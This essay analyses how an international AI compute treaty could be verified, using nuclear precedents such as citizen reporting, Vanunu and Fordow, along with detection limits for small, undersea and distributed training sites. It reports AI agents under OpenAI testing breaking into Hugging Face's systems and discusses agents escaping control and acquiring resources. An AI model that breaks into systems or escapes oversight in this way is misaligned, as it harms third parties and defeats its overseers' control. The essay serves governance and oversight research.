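In March 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard drafted a memo for President Roosevelt on controlling atomic bombs after the war. He wanted inspectors to be able to ask physicists and engineers everywhere about violations, but he knew of a discouraging precedent from Germany after the First World War. Many Germans had been willing to tell Allied inspectors about violations of the arms limits, but those who did were tried for espionage in German courts and given heavy sentences, according to a 2009 account by the International Panel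 on Fissile Materials.

Melman's *Inspection for Disarmament* (1958) turned the idea into a plan called "inspection by the people". He estimated that a state would need 200 to 400 large missiles to devastate a large country, and that building them would take 40,000 to 80,000 person-years. Many people would therefore know about the program, and any one of them could reveal it by defecting. A treaty would oblige citizens to report violations, and inspectors would advertise what to look for. Inspectors would also mail themselves test letters from around the country to check that nobody was intercepting reports. RAND's *Psychological inspection* (1960) described a similar approach as looking for violations "in people, not in places".

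Pollsters in six countries asked what people thought of it.

| Country | Favored a duty to report secret weapons work | Would report it themselves |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 73% | 80% |
| Great Britain | 54% | 50% |
| France | 74% | 63% |
| West Germany | 86% | 73% |
| India | 71% | 63% |
| Japan | 80% | 83% |

These answers probably overstate people's willingness to report their own government. Portnoy (1971), in *Arms Control Procedure*, noticed that the question was about "someone" making forbidden weapons, and many people may have pictured a criminal.

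Portnoy thought popular reporting needed enough willing people, a safe channel, an authority able to check reports, and a good chance that a willing person would learn of a violation and recognize it. The last condition depends heavily on how many people are involved. If each of n people independently has a probability p of reporting:

chance of at least one report = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Insiders are much more likely to expose a large secret program than a small one. If p is one in a thousand, a project that employs 1,000 people has a 63% chance of exposure, while one that employs twelve has about a 1% chance. Breaking the draft AI treaty's main limit in ninety days would take forty servers, which a dozen people could probably run.

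The physicist Joseph Rotblat, who had left the American bomb project in 1944, revived the idea after the Cold War. His *Societal Verification* (1993) defines the term as monitoring that involves the whole community instead of specialized technology. He wanted every country to make reporting violations a legal right and duty. He put most hope in scientists and engineers, 84% of whom had told the pollsters they would report violations, compared with 69% of other people. States have not taken up the proposal. Negotiators of the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons considered a "Rotblat clause" but did not agree to it, according to *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* (Al-Sayed, Glaser and Mian, 2023).

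### Where governments punish reporting

The formula assumes that people decide independently. A government that threatens its scientists, or persuades them that the other side is cheating, lowers everyone's willingness to report at once. The Soviet biological weapons program shows how well this can work. Ken Alibek learned soon after joining in 1975 that the work violated a treaty the Soviet Union had signed. His superiors also told him that the United States had a secret program, and he kept working. The program grew to employ tens of thousands of people, yet no senior scientist revealed it to the West until Vladimir Pasechnik defected in 1989.

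Melman conceded that inspectors in the Soviet bloc might have to work almost entirely without public help. Portnoy was more hopeful. He saw no reason to think Soviet scientists would be less willing to help than others, and noted that Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had said in 1960 that he would sign such a proposal "at any time", though nobody held him to it. Rotblat argued that a dictatorship would have to choose between rejecting the treaty, which would bring sanctions, and admitting monitoring offices where citizens could report. However, these offices would not protect a scientist's family from retaliation after a report.

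Citizen reporting would therefore expose violations mainly in countries that tolerate it. Under an agreement between the United States and China, American insiders would probably reveal more than Chinese ones. The United States might reasonably ask for more inspections to compensate.

Anonymity would reduce the danger, but Rotblat wanted inspectors to ignore anonymous reports because he feared hoaxes. The International Panel on Fissile Materials points out that many insiders will speak only if nobody can identify them. An authority could accept anonymous reports as leads and act only on what it could confirm, but it would have to reject many of them. Portnoy found that the European Commission on Human Rights had received over 4,600 applications since 1953 and dismissed about 95% of them without asking the accused government to comment.

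### What Mordechai Vanunu revealed

Mordechai Vanunu worked as a technician from 1976 to 1985 at Dimona, the secret site where Israel makes plutonium. Over two nights in September 1985 he took about sixty photographs inside it, and the following year he gave them and his notes to Britain's Sunday Times. The newspaper's article *Revealed* reported in October 1986 that Israel had 100 to 200 nuclear weapons, about ten times as many as earlier estimates. Theodore Taylor, a former American bomb designer who studied the material, said there should "no longer be any doubt" that Israel was a nuclear weapons state, according to MERIP's *Recipe for an Israeli Nuclear Arsenal* (1986). Many experts had already suspected this, but earlier reports had lacked an identifiable source, as *Israel's nuclear ambiguity* notes.

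Vanunu also knew figures that no satellite could have photographed. Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin (2021), in *Plutonium and Tritium Production in Israel’s Dimona Reactor, 1964–2020*, checked them against a computer model of the reactor. He had said that a solution with about 0.175 grams of plutonium per liter flowed through one unit of the separation plant at 20.9 liters an hour. The plant ran day and night for about 242 days a year:

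0.175 g × 20.9 × 24 hours × 242 days ≈ 21 kg a year

Allowing for interruptions, Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin settled on 20 kg, twice what they think the reactor made in the 1960s. They estimate that its thermal power had risen from about 40 MW to 86 MW. The cooling towers look the same in satellite images taken since the early 1970s, so an analyst with only the images would have had no reason to suspect an increase. The unchanged towers are also a reason to doubt the increase, and the two researchers simply assume that Israel upgraded the cooling equipment in some way.

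Part of Vanunu's evidence was misleading. He also said how many finished pieces of plutonium the plant made each week. That implied production of 35 to 40 kg a year, the figure The Sunday Times published. Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin think this figure was most likely wrong, perhaps because some pieces contained plutonium recycled from older weapons. Their own production rates imply a total of roughly 370 kg by the end of 1985, enough for about 90 weapons at 4 kg each, which is slightly below the newspaper's range.

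An engineer at an AI company could supply the equivalent figures for a training run, such as how many chips it used, how many days they ran and how many tokens it trained on. But the engineer might misunderstand the figures, for example by counting a run that crashed and restarted as two runs.

Israeli agents kidnapped Vanunu before his disclosure was published, and a court tried him for it in secret and sentenced him to 18 years in prison. He spent ten years in solitary confinement. Israel released him in 2004 but would not let him leave the country, and police arrested him again in December 2009 for meeting a foreigner, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Israel arrests Mordechi Vanunu, again* (2009). No treaty could have helped him, because Israel had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and so was not violating it.

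### Missing papers

Scientists can also reveal a secret program when they stop publishing. In early 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving in the air force, looked through foreign journals in a university library. He found that papers on nuclear fission had almost disappeared, and that nobody had responded to an important discovery he had helped make in 1940. He correctly concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb in secret, and in April he wrote to Stalin. American physicists had agreed to withhold their results, partly at Szilard's urging. Flerov's letter was not the first warning, though, because Soviet spies in Britain had already reported on bomb research there.

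Rotblat wanted scientific organizations to look for this kind of evidence systematically. They would keep a register of specialists and note who changed jobs or stopped publishing, and which institutions hired more young scientists than their stated work required. Monitors could do the same for AI using papers, conference programs and professional networking sites.

However, silence is weaker evidence in AI than it was in fission research. Fission papers stopped appearing across the whole field within a short time, whereas AI companies already keep many results secret for commercial reasons. OpenAI withheld the size and training compute of GPT-4 in March 2023, citing competition and safety. A ban on some research, like the one in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, would make silence even harder to interpret, because researchers who obeyed it would also stop publishing. Job changes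 might be more informative. If twenty specialists in large training runs left different companies for one institute with no known computing resources, a monitor should find out why.

Research leaves much less physical evidence than a data center does, so Scher and colleagues would enforce their proposed limits on research partly through interviews and whistleblowers. Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that these methods are likely to be effective and could check many kinds of claims, including those about chip production.

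### Legal protection for AI whistleblowers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 FLOP. It forbids them from punishing employees who report a violation of the act or a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, defined as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. But the act's main protections cover only staff whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents, so a technician who installs chips would probably not qualify. These protections apply to reports made to managers, the state attorney general or federal authorities, but not to reports made to a civilian monitor or a foreign inspector.

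The California act also requires the state's emergency services office to accept reports of critical safety incidents from any member of the public. This is a small version of inspection by the people, though it creates no duty to report.

The European Commission's AI Office opened an encrypted channel for anonymous reports in November 2025. Since August 2026, EU whistleblower law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. It can also protect someone who goes public, for instance if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger is imminent. It generally doesn't cover classified information, which might include much of what insiders know about a government's AI projects.

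The United States has no equivalent federal law specifically for AI. Senators from both parties proposed one, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025. It would cover reports to federal officials and Congress about serious dangers even if the company had broken no law, which matters because much of what worries AI researchers is legal.

Chinese rules let users report unlawful generative AI services to the authorities, and the cybersecurity law requires officials to keep informants' identities confidential. But under the criminal law, a person who illegally gives state secrets or intelligence to a foreign organization normally faces five to ten years in prison, with a life sentence possible in the worst cases. If the government had ordered a violation, a Chinese engineer could therefore report it to the government but would have no safe way to report it to anyone else.

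An agreement could address part of this problem with a clause like Rotblat's that requires each state to name the international inspectorate as a lawful recipient of reports. The nuclear system offers little precedent because, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials, the IAEA had no formal channel for individuals to report violations as of 2009.

### What AI insiders have disclosed

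The most useful recent disclosures have included documents. In August 2025 Reuters published parts of an internal Meta rulebook that allowed the company's chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children. Meta said it had removed those passages and confirmed that the document was genuine, so readers did not need to know or trust whoever had leaked it.

Testimony without documents is harder to judge. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook policy director, told a Senate subcommittee in April 2025 that the company had briefed Chinese officials on AI and that its Llama models had helped DeepSeek. Meta called her testimony false. She left in 2017, years before Llama existed, so she could have had direct knowledge only of the briefings.

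Other insiders have mainly given warnings. NDTV reported that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, before his shares vested, and warned that AI could kill all humans. Giving up the shares suggests he meant it, but a monitor can't check a prediction the way Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin checked Vanunu's flow rates. None of these three disclosures included the amount of compute used for a training run. Outside evaluators working inside companies might eventually provide such figures.

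### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Victims sometimes have better evidence than insiders and more freedom to publish it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a model-hosting company. OpenAI's technical report and Fortune's coverage give the order of events.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 to 13 July | The agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
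| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible |
| 26 August | OpenAI and two research groups, METR and Redwood, publish reports |

The public therefore learned of the intrusion four days before OpenAI identified the cause. Hugging Face could examine its own systems and did not need OpenAI's permission to publish. A rule that relied only on developers to report incidents would have produced no report during those four days, because OpenAI did not yet know it had anything to report.

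The victim's evidence also had limits. METR later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, but only by studying records from OpenAI's side. The public got that account almost six weeks after the first disclosure. Other victims may keep quiet to avoid embarrassment or lawsuits.

An illegal training run might have no victim of this kind. Neighbors would probably be the most likely to notice one, since they can hear the generators and see the trucks. Residents' complaints helped draw attention to xAI's turbines in Memphis. The International Panel on Fissile Materials notes that local groups near nuclear sites often become expert in what happens there, and that some attract whistleblowers from inside the sites.

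### Public traces of AI outside human control

The public can also report how AI systems behave. Rose Gottemoeller, a US arms control official, suggested that sensors in citizens' phones might help detect treaty violations (Bansak, 2012). The AI equivalent is a user posting a worrying conversation with a chatbot.

In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) examined how well such evidence could reveal loss of control, meaning AI systems that operate outside human control. They reviewed research from several fields and interviewed 14 unnamed specialists in areas including nuclear open-source analysis, cybersecurity and human rights investigations. They considered an agent that escapes and acquires resources, and one that an institution installs legitimately but that exceeds its intended role. They rated twelve possible traces, including these six.

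| Trace | Feasibility | Detection value |
|---|---|---|
| Users' transcripts of disobedient or manipulative behavior | High | High |
| Output far more thorough or sophisticated than the task needs | High | High |
| Network traffic to companies that run AI models | Medium | High |
| Unexpected connections or copying between servers | Low; high with regulatory access | High |
| Procurement records, budgets and filings | High | Medium |
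| Activity at a pace no human could sustain | Medium | Low |

The ratings are informed judgments, not measured detection rates. Transcripts have the best record in practice. The Loss of Control Observatory, a project of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in Britain, has used them to document hundreds of incidents. But people post the strangest conversations, and some people may have provoked or invented theirs, so the number of transcripts doesn't measure how common such incidents are.

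Bollinger and colleagues are too optimistic about network traffic. They call it the most reliable detection point and say that monitoring it needs no privileged access, but they also say that cloud companies are the ones who can see it. Their "medium" feasibility rating seems too high for anyone else.

The paper describes open-source analysis as "complementary, not primary". It can reveal anomalies and help make the case for access to private records, but it can't detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence. When the paper was published on 23 June 2026, nobody had confirmed a real case on which to test its framework. The attack on Hugging Face, which began 18 days later, fits the paper's view fairly well, since the first public report came from the victim and the explanation came from the developer's private records.

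Most of these traces come from what a model does after training, so they would be little help in detecting a breach of a training limit. An agent that runs entirely on its owner's machines also leaves fewer of them, because no cloud company handles its traffic.

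## Small, hidden and dispersed computing sites

The fewer people a project employs, the less likely it is that one of them will report it, and a small site is harder to see. Nuclear monitors faced this problem when states turned from reactors to centrifuges. A reactor has to release heat, and satellites have tracked warm water from South Korea's Younggwang nuclear plant up to 100 kilometers from its outlet (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026, *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*). Separating plutonium from spent fuel also releases krypton-85, a radioactive gas that sensors can detect in the air.

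These signatures appear only once a plant is running. Syria hid a reactor inside an ordinary-looking building. Israel bombed it in September 2007, before it started up, and the public learned of it only afterward.

### Fordow

Monitors have less to look for at a centrifuge plant. Iran built one in tunnels under a mountain at Fordow, near Qom, with room for about 3,000 centrifuges, compared with 50,000 at Natanz. If each centrifuge did 1 separative work unit a year, the plant could make enough material for roughly one weapon a year, by Albright and Hinderstein's ratio. Its centrifuges probably need less than a megawatt of electricity.

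On 21 September 2009, Iran told the IAEA that it was building a second enrichment plant. Four days later, the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced the site, and American officials said that intelligence agencies had been watching it for years. Civilian analysts, including those at the Institute for Science and International Security, found the site's tunnels in commercial satellite images within days.

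Analysts could have bought such images of Fordow much earlier. The IAEA later reported that commercial images showed construction there from 2002 to 2004 and again from 2006. But a tunnel can have many uses, and analysts had no reason to suspect this one. Even now, images reveal little about the inside. After the United States bombed Fordow in June 2025, satellite images showed holes in the mountain but not whether the centrifuges had survived.

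Fordow fits the pattern in Baker's four cases, in which intelligence agencies usually found the site and civilians added detail. The agencies found Fordow well before Iran started enriching there, around the end of 2011.

### The size at which detection fails

In their July 2026 study, Koopmanschap and Barten examined how small a computing site can be before each method of finding it stops working. They start from the principle that any capacity large enough to break an agreement must be under control, which gives enforcers three tasks:

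- **Preventing escape:** making sure that monitored sites do not break the rules.
- **Preventing uncontrolled acquisition:** making sure that every new chip goes to a monitored site.
- **Detecting hidden capacity:** finding existing chips that nobody has declared.

They think a lower compute threshold makes known sites and new chips more expensive to monitor, but not fundamentally harder. Inspectors can check chips one at a time, and only a few companies can make them. As a last resort, states could cut the power to a monitored site or halt chip production, but neither measure would affect a site that nobody had found.

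Smaller sites are harder to find, mainly because their cooling equipment looks more ordinary. The last column of the table assumes that the chips run at 40% of their peak speed.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling equipment | Training compute in 90 days (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Rows of cooling towers or a large chiller plant | 3 × 10^25 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on a hospital or hotel | 3 × 10^24 |
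| 100 | 0.1 MW | Units like those on many shops and offices | 3 × 10^23 |

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that the smallest data center recognizable in satellite images is about 10 MW. A site of that size can fit its computers into about 2,000 square meters, and a row of cooling towers would look odd beside such a small building. Their main evidence is a test in which an image-classification program recognized every data center above 10 MW and missed all four below it.

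Those four sites drew between 0.5 and 3.2 MW, so the test doesn't show where between 3.2 and 10 MW detection fails. The true limit could be 4 or 5 MW. However, finding data centers across a whole country is harder than recognizing one in a picture. About 3% of the millions of smaller commercial buildings in the United States have a cooling tower, which leaves more than 100,000 candidates. Most have modest rooftop units that an analyst could quickly rule out, but the analyst would still have to look at them.

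The limit is also better expressed in megawatts than in chips, because computing per watt improves about 1.6-fold a year, according to Scher and Thiergart. At the ratio Epoch AI gives for Abilene, a 10 MW site would already hold about 12,400 H100-equivalents, and after two more years at that rate it would hold over 30,000. A civilian who could find every site above 10 MW would therefore miss more computing each year.

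Electricity records have a similar limit. Data centers draw power steadily day and night, as do smelters, paper mills and cold stores. The United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mines, with an average capacity of 75 MW. A 0.1 MW computing site looks like a great many other commercial customers, and a site that generates its own power may not appear in a utility's records.

These limits assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a state is, Koopmanschap and Barten think monitors cannot rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. Their only upper bound, the roughly one million untraced chips in the global balance, is not firm.

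Whether a 10 MW detection limit is good enough depends on the agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten list the thresholds in several proposals. Aguirre's proposal would ban computing systems faster than 10^20 FLOP/s, or about 100,000 H100s. Satellites should usually reveal systems that large. Miotti and colleagues would set the limit at 10^19 FLOP/s, or 10,000 H100s, which is about the smallest size satellites can detect. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require monitoring above 16 H100-equivalents, about 1/600 of that size.

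### Whether hidden capacity really fails first

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that detecting hidden capacity will fail first as the threshold falls. They are probably right, but their comparison is uneven. They assume a complete system for known sites and new chips, with inspectors permanently on site and every chip tracked from the factory, but for hidden sites they count mostly what existing methods have achieved. The dummy servers in the Super Micro case suggest that a real chip register might also fail.

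The paper openly leaves out legal and political obstacles, which could stop inspectors well before the technical limits do. It also leaves out ordinary graphics cards and the question of how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. Some of its evidence has since improved. It uses Epoch's database as it stood at launch, and the share of the world's computing that the database covers had roughly tripled by November.

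If states managed to track all new chips, the hidden stock could not grow. Monitors would need to find only chips that existed when the agreement began, and those would gradually fail or become obsolete. Nuclear inspectors don't have this advantage, because plutonium stays usable for far longer than chips do.

Baker and colleagues also treat hidden data centers and "large, decentralized collections of AI chips" as something inspectors must check for separately from declared sites. Network taps and power sensors are of little use until someone has found the chips, so finding them would depend mostly on whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues study the use of thousands of chips for several months, so they don't claim that these methods would catch a few dozen servers.

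### What civilians could do

Civilians can use only some of the methods that Koopmanschap and Barten consider.

| Method | Who can use it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Anyone who can pay | Sites below about 10 MW look ordinary |
| Permits, company documents, sales records | Anyone, where they are public | Smaller sites leave fewer records |
| Aircraft and drones | Anyone allowed to fly there | Sharper pictures, but only of the outside |
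| Utility power records | Utilities and governments | Other businesses use power in the same way |
| Vibration and noise sensors | Someone with access to the area | Can confirm a suspected site but not search a country |
| Intercepted communications, secret informants | Intelligence agencies | Outsiders can't judge how well they work |

To find a computing site below about 10 MW, a civilian monitor would depend on a tip or a document. A tip would be less useful than it was at Fordow, where analysts who knew the area could look for tunnel entrances. An analyst who received the address of a 1 MW computing site might buy a sharp image and see an office building with air conditioning. Someone would have to go inside to confirm what it was, and that would require an agreement or the owner's permission.

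Civilians could still help inspectors choose where to go. If a tip, a server purchase and an unusual power connection all pointed to the same building, inspectors would have a reasonable case for visiting it, even though each piece of evidence was weak by itself.

### Data centers under the sea

Some people have suggested that a state could hide its chips underwater. Teague and colleagues tested the idea for a training run on 100,000 H100-equivalents. Companies have put computers on the seabed, but on a much smaller scale. Microsoft kept a capsule of 864 servers, which drew 240 kW, off Orkney, in Scotland, from 2018 to 2020. It ended the project in 2024. The Chinese company Highlander operates capsules off Hainan, and its newer site near Shanghai, which is only partly submerged, was running at 2.3 MW in May 2026. A cluster of 100,000 chips would need 150 to 200 MW, at least 65 times as much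 as the Shanghai site was using.

Teague and colleagues judge that power and cooling would be manageable. Undersea cables already carry gigawatts, and seawater is a good coolant. The main obstacle is maintenance. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would have one about every half hour. Many common repairs require a technician to unplug a component or clean dust off an optical fiber.

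Microsoft's capsule is only weak evidence against this. Fewer than 1% of its servers failed, about an eighth of the rate on land, partly because the company had filled it with dry nitrogen and no staff were there to bump into things. But the capsule contained no graphics processors of the kind used for AI training, and nitrogen does not prevent failures in optical links. A state could install a lot of spare equipment to replace what fails, but that would be expensive and slow.

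Better software might lower this obstacle. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google, presents a training method in which groups of chips don't wait for one another, so a failure in one group leaves the rest working. In a simulation with 1.2 million chips, a system with eight groups spent 88% of its time on useful work, compared with 58% for a single group. However, the simulation returns failed chips to service after a delay, while chips in a sealed capsule would stay broken until a ship raised the capsule.

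Outsiders would struggle to detect an underwater data center capsule once it is running. Its heat would usually disperse before reaching the surface, and ordinary satellite cameras can't see that deep. Microphones would probably have to be within 5 to 20 kilometers, often inside the state's territorial waters. Even at that range, a transformer sounds much the same whether it supplies a data center or a wind farm.

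Construction would be easier to notice. Teague and colleagues assume that 20 to 30 shipyards in the world could make the pressure vessels. Only about 60 ships lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can lay the heavy power cables that a large cluster would need. These ships carry transponders that broadcast their position, and radar satellites can spot ships whose transponders are off. Civilians already use this technique to look for illegal fishing. If the state had laid the cable before anyone was watching, civilians would have little evidence of the construction, but they could still look for repair ships, which would have to keep coming back.

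Teague and colleagues conclude that a state is more likely to hide chips underground or in ordinary industrial buildings than at sea. That seems right, because technicians could reach the chips easily. The study should therefore make monitors less worried about hidden sites at sea, but no less worried about those on land.

### Training spread over many sites

Developers prefer to train a model in one place because the chips must constantly exchange results. The simplest way to divide a training run between sites is to give each site a copy of the model and a share of the data. Each site calculates how its copy should change, the sites average their changes, and every copy starts the next step from the same point. The sites normally exchange changes at every step, so they need extremely fast links.

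A rich company could build those links. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* analyzes a 10 GW training run divided among 23 American sites on a 4,800-kilometer fiber network. Each step would take about five seconds of calculation and a quarter of a second of communication. The links would have to carry 6 petabits per second, about thirty times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable, but the network would add less than 1% to the cost of building the data centers and at most five days to a hundred-day run. Epoch expects companies to keep choosing single campuses where they can get enough power, because long links can fail and every additional site needs its own permits.

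Satellites could easily find all 23 sites because each would draw hundreds of megawatts. A monitor's likely mistake would be to treat a single run spread across the sites as 23 smaller ones.

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish this kind of training, on several large clusters, from "decentralized" training, in which many contributors pool their chips. Those contributors usually have ordinary internet connections, which are far too slow for an exchange at every step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that the simple method would take 5,000 years to train a model the size of DeepSeek's V3 over home connections.

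Researchers have found two main ways to cut the traffic. In a method called DiLoCo, on which Google's newer one builds, each site trains independently for up to several hundred steps before it exchanges anything. Sites can also compress what they send. Both make training less efficient, and the inefficiency grows with the number of sites. Epoch reports that going from one site to eight has the same effect as dividing the available compute by 1.5, and a simple extrapolation suggests that a run on 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as a centralized one.

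The best-documented large example is Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, trained it on about 1.1 trillion tokens with participants who could join and leave freely, and compressed the exchanges more than 146-fold. The usual formula gives its training compute:

6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP

The model scored higher than Meta's LLaMA-2-70B on MMLU, a common test of general knowledge (67.1% compared with 65.6%), but somewhat lower on several other tests. This is an impressive engineering result, though Clark (2026) points out in *ImportAI 449* that LLaMA 2 dates from 2023. Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B* announces a distributed run with 100 billion parameters, but this is the developer's own claim, and a parameter count alone doesn't show how much compute a run used.

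Covenant-72B used about half the compute at which the draft treaty would ban training, and nearly fifty times the level at which it would require approval. The treaty's chip rule would also have applied, because each participant needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which together slightly exceed the rule's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents. Covenant shows that training over the internet works at this scale. It doesn't show that such training could be hidden from monitors, because the project was public and recruited participants openly.

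In December 2025, Epoch estimated that the largest training runs conducted over the internet had used about a thousandth of the compute of Grok 4, a frontier model. Their compute had been growing about twentyfold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier models, so they would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued. Epoch doubts that they will catch up, because volunteers are unlikely to assemble enough chips this decade. But a government could order its companies to contribute chips, so this reasoning is less reassuring about states.

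### What dispersal does to the rules

Dispersal mainly weakens rules that apply to individual sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares it to money launderers dividing a large deposit into amounts too small for banks to report. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, finds that many small sites could together exceed limits that none of them exceeds alone, though at extra cost. To counter this, Rahman recommends chip registries, whistleblower programs and inspections.

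Large AI runs currently depend on specialized chips from a few suppliers, and a dispersed run needs more of them than a centralized one. Counting chips by owner is therefore still useful when counting them by building is not. Mueller takes the more pessimistic view that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require control over computing in general. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls this the strongest skeptical position in the literature. It would be convincing if large runs could use any computer.

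Uranium enrichment is harder to disperse without leaving evidence than AI training is. A state could divide enrichment among several small centrifuge halls, but it would have to move uranium between them in heavy cylinders, which inspectors could intercept and weigh. Training sites exchange only data, and because most internet traffic is encrypted, an outsider who noticed the connection would still not know what it carried.

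### How long monitors have

The IAEA plans its inspections around the time a state would need to turn material into a bomb. Its goal is to detect the loss of a bomb's worth of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within about a month, and of low-enriched uranium within a year. AI inspectors could plan the same way, but they would have very little time to detect some training runs.

| Activity | Time needed |
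|---|---|
| Fordow, from renewed construction in 2006 to first enrichment | About 5 years |
| Horinger, from land clearing to first operating building | 20 months |
| Reaching 10^24 FLOP on 100 H100s | 290 days |
| Reaching 10^24 FLOP on 1,000 H100s | 29 days |
| Reaching 10^24 FLOP on 10,000 H100s | 3 days |

The last three rows again assume 40% of peak speed. Most civilian evidence, including company accounts and court files, arrives too late to stop such runs. Monitors therefore have the best chance of detecting a large site during construction, when they have a year or more to notice the cleared land and cooling equipment. Intelligence agencies had the same opportunity during Fordow's long construction.

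A small site may need no construction, because servers can go into an existing building within days or weeks. But it has fewer chips, so its operator would have to run them for longer to do the same amount of computation as a large site. That gives an employee more time to report the site and an inspector more time to follow up a tip. Using many small sites at once would shorten the run, but it would require more chips, and more people would probably know about it.

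## Software progress and dual-use computing

The compute needed to reach a given capability falls every year as researchers find better algorithms and training data, but all of these times assume that it is fixed. Outsiders can't observe the fall directly. A better algorithm may be a few lines of code that an engineer can memorize and take to another company. It runs on the same chips in the same building, so satellite images, customs records and company accounts would look the same before and after a developer adopted it. Outsiders usually learn of an improvement because somebody publishes it or because a new model is better than its compute would suggest.

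### How fast the compute requirement falls

Algorithmic efficiency triples when developers need only a third as much training compute to reach the same capability. To estimate how fast it grows, researchers need the training compute, release dates and test scores of many models, but developers often withhold how much compute they used.

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used over 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a set score halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold reduction each year. Their estimate covers only pre-training, so it leaves out the reasoning methods behind recent models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists two similar figures: a guess of about fourfold by Anthropic's chief executive and an estimate of about threefold based on the prices of open models.

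Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got a higher figure by combining 38 benchmarks into one capability scale. They first looked at families of Llama models, each trained by one recipe at several sizes, to see how much capability rises with compute alone. Then they measured how much faster the best models had improved than compute could explain:

yearly efficiency gain = exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

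The first number is the unexplained rise in capability per year, and the second is the rise that comes from multiplying compute by about 2.7. The second is very uncertain. The Llama 2 models alone imply a fourfold gain per year, while the Llama 3.1 models imply a twentyfold gain.

In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher, who helped draft the treaty described earlier, instead estimated how fast the compute needed to match a capability falls once a model has reached it. For each of a dozen capability levels, he fitted a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The median rate of decline was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by his own judgment was 57-fold.

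The results for single levels ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold. A commenter objected that such a wide range showed the method was unreliable, and that newer models may score well partly because developers tune them to the tests. But the commenter also predicted that the compute needed to match one DeepSeek model would fall about 13-fold in a year, and so disputed the method more than the speed of progress.

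| Source | What it measures | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012 to 2023 | 3x | 1.5x to 64x, recalculated with newer data |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | The most capable models, mostly pre-training | 6x | 1x to 50x |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* | Matching a capability that already exists, 2023 to 2025 | 16x to 60x | 2x to 200x, around a forecast of 20x |

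The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter by one of its researchers, gives a guess of tenfold for all stages of training, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. The evidence therefore supports progress of severalfold a year but no particular number.

Catching up is faster partly because of distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one. According to Epoch AI, an early example called DistilBERT kept 97% of the larger model's abilities and needed 3% of the compute. A monitor should therefore take the catch-up figures seriously for a capability that some available model already has, but the lower figures are more relevant to a capability that nobody has reached, because there is no better model to learn from.

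### How a training run could drop out of sight

Suppose a capability takes 10^26 FLOP today. For a 90-day run at 35% utilization, a developer would need:

10^26 ÷ (10^15 × 7,776,000 × 0.35) ≈ 37,000 H100s

At about a kilowatt per chip, the site would draw 37 MW, well above the roughly 10 MW at which satellite detection starts to fail. The table shows how the site would shrink.

| Efficiency gain per year | H100s needed after three years | Power | Time until the site is below 10 MW |
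|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 1,400 | 1.4 MW | 14 months |
| 6x | 170 | 0.17 MW | 9 months |
| 16x | 9 | 0.009 MW | 6 months |

At 60x a year, the run would need only a sixth of one chip after three years, which mostly shows that nobody should extrapolate such a high rate for that long. But even at 3x, a run that now needs an industrial campus would fit in a building with as much cooling equipment as a hotel. If computing per watt also keeps improving 1.6-fold a year, newer chips would cut the site's power from 1.4 MW to about 0.3 MW.

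The calculation assumes that efficiency keeps improving at a constant rate, that the violator knows the latest methods, and that those methods work as well in small runs as in large ones. It also leaves out the experiments that come before the final run. A secret project that had to rediscover other companies' methods would need more chips than the table shows. One that trained for a year would need only about a quarter as many.

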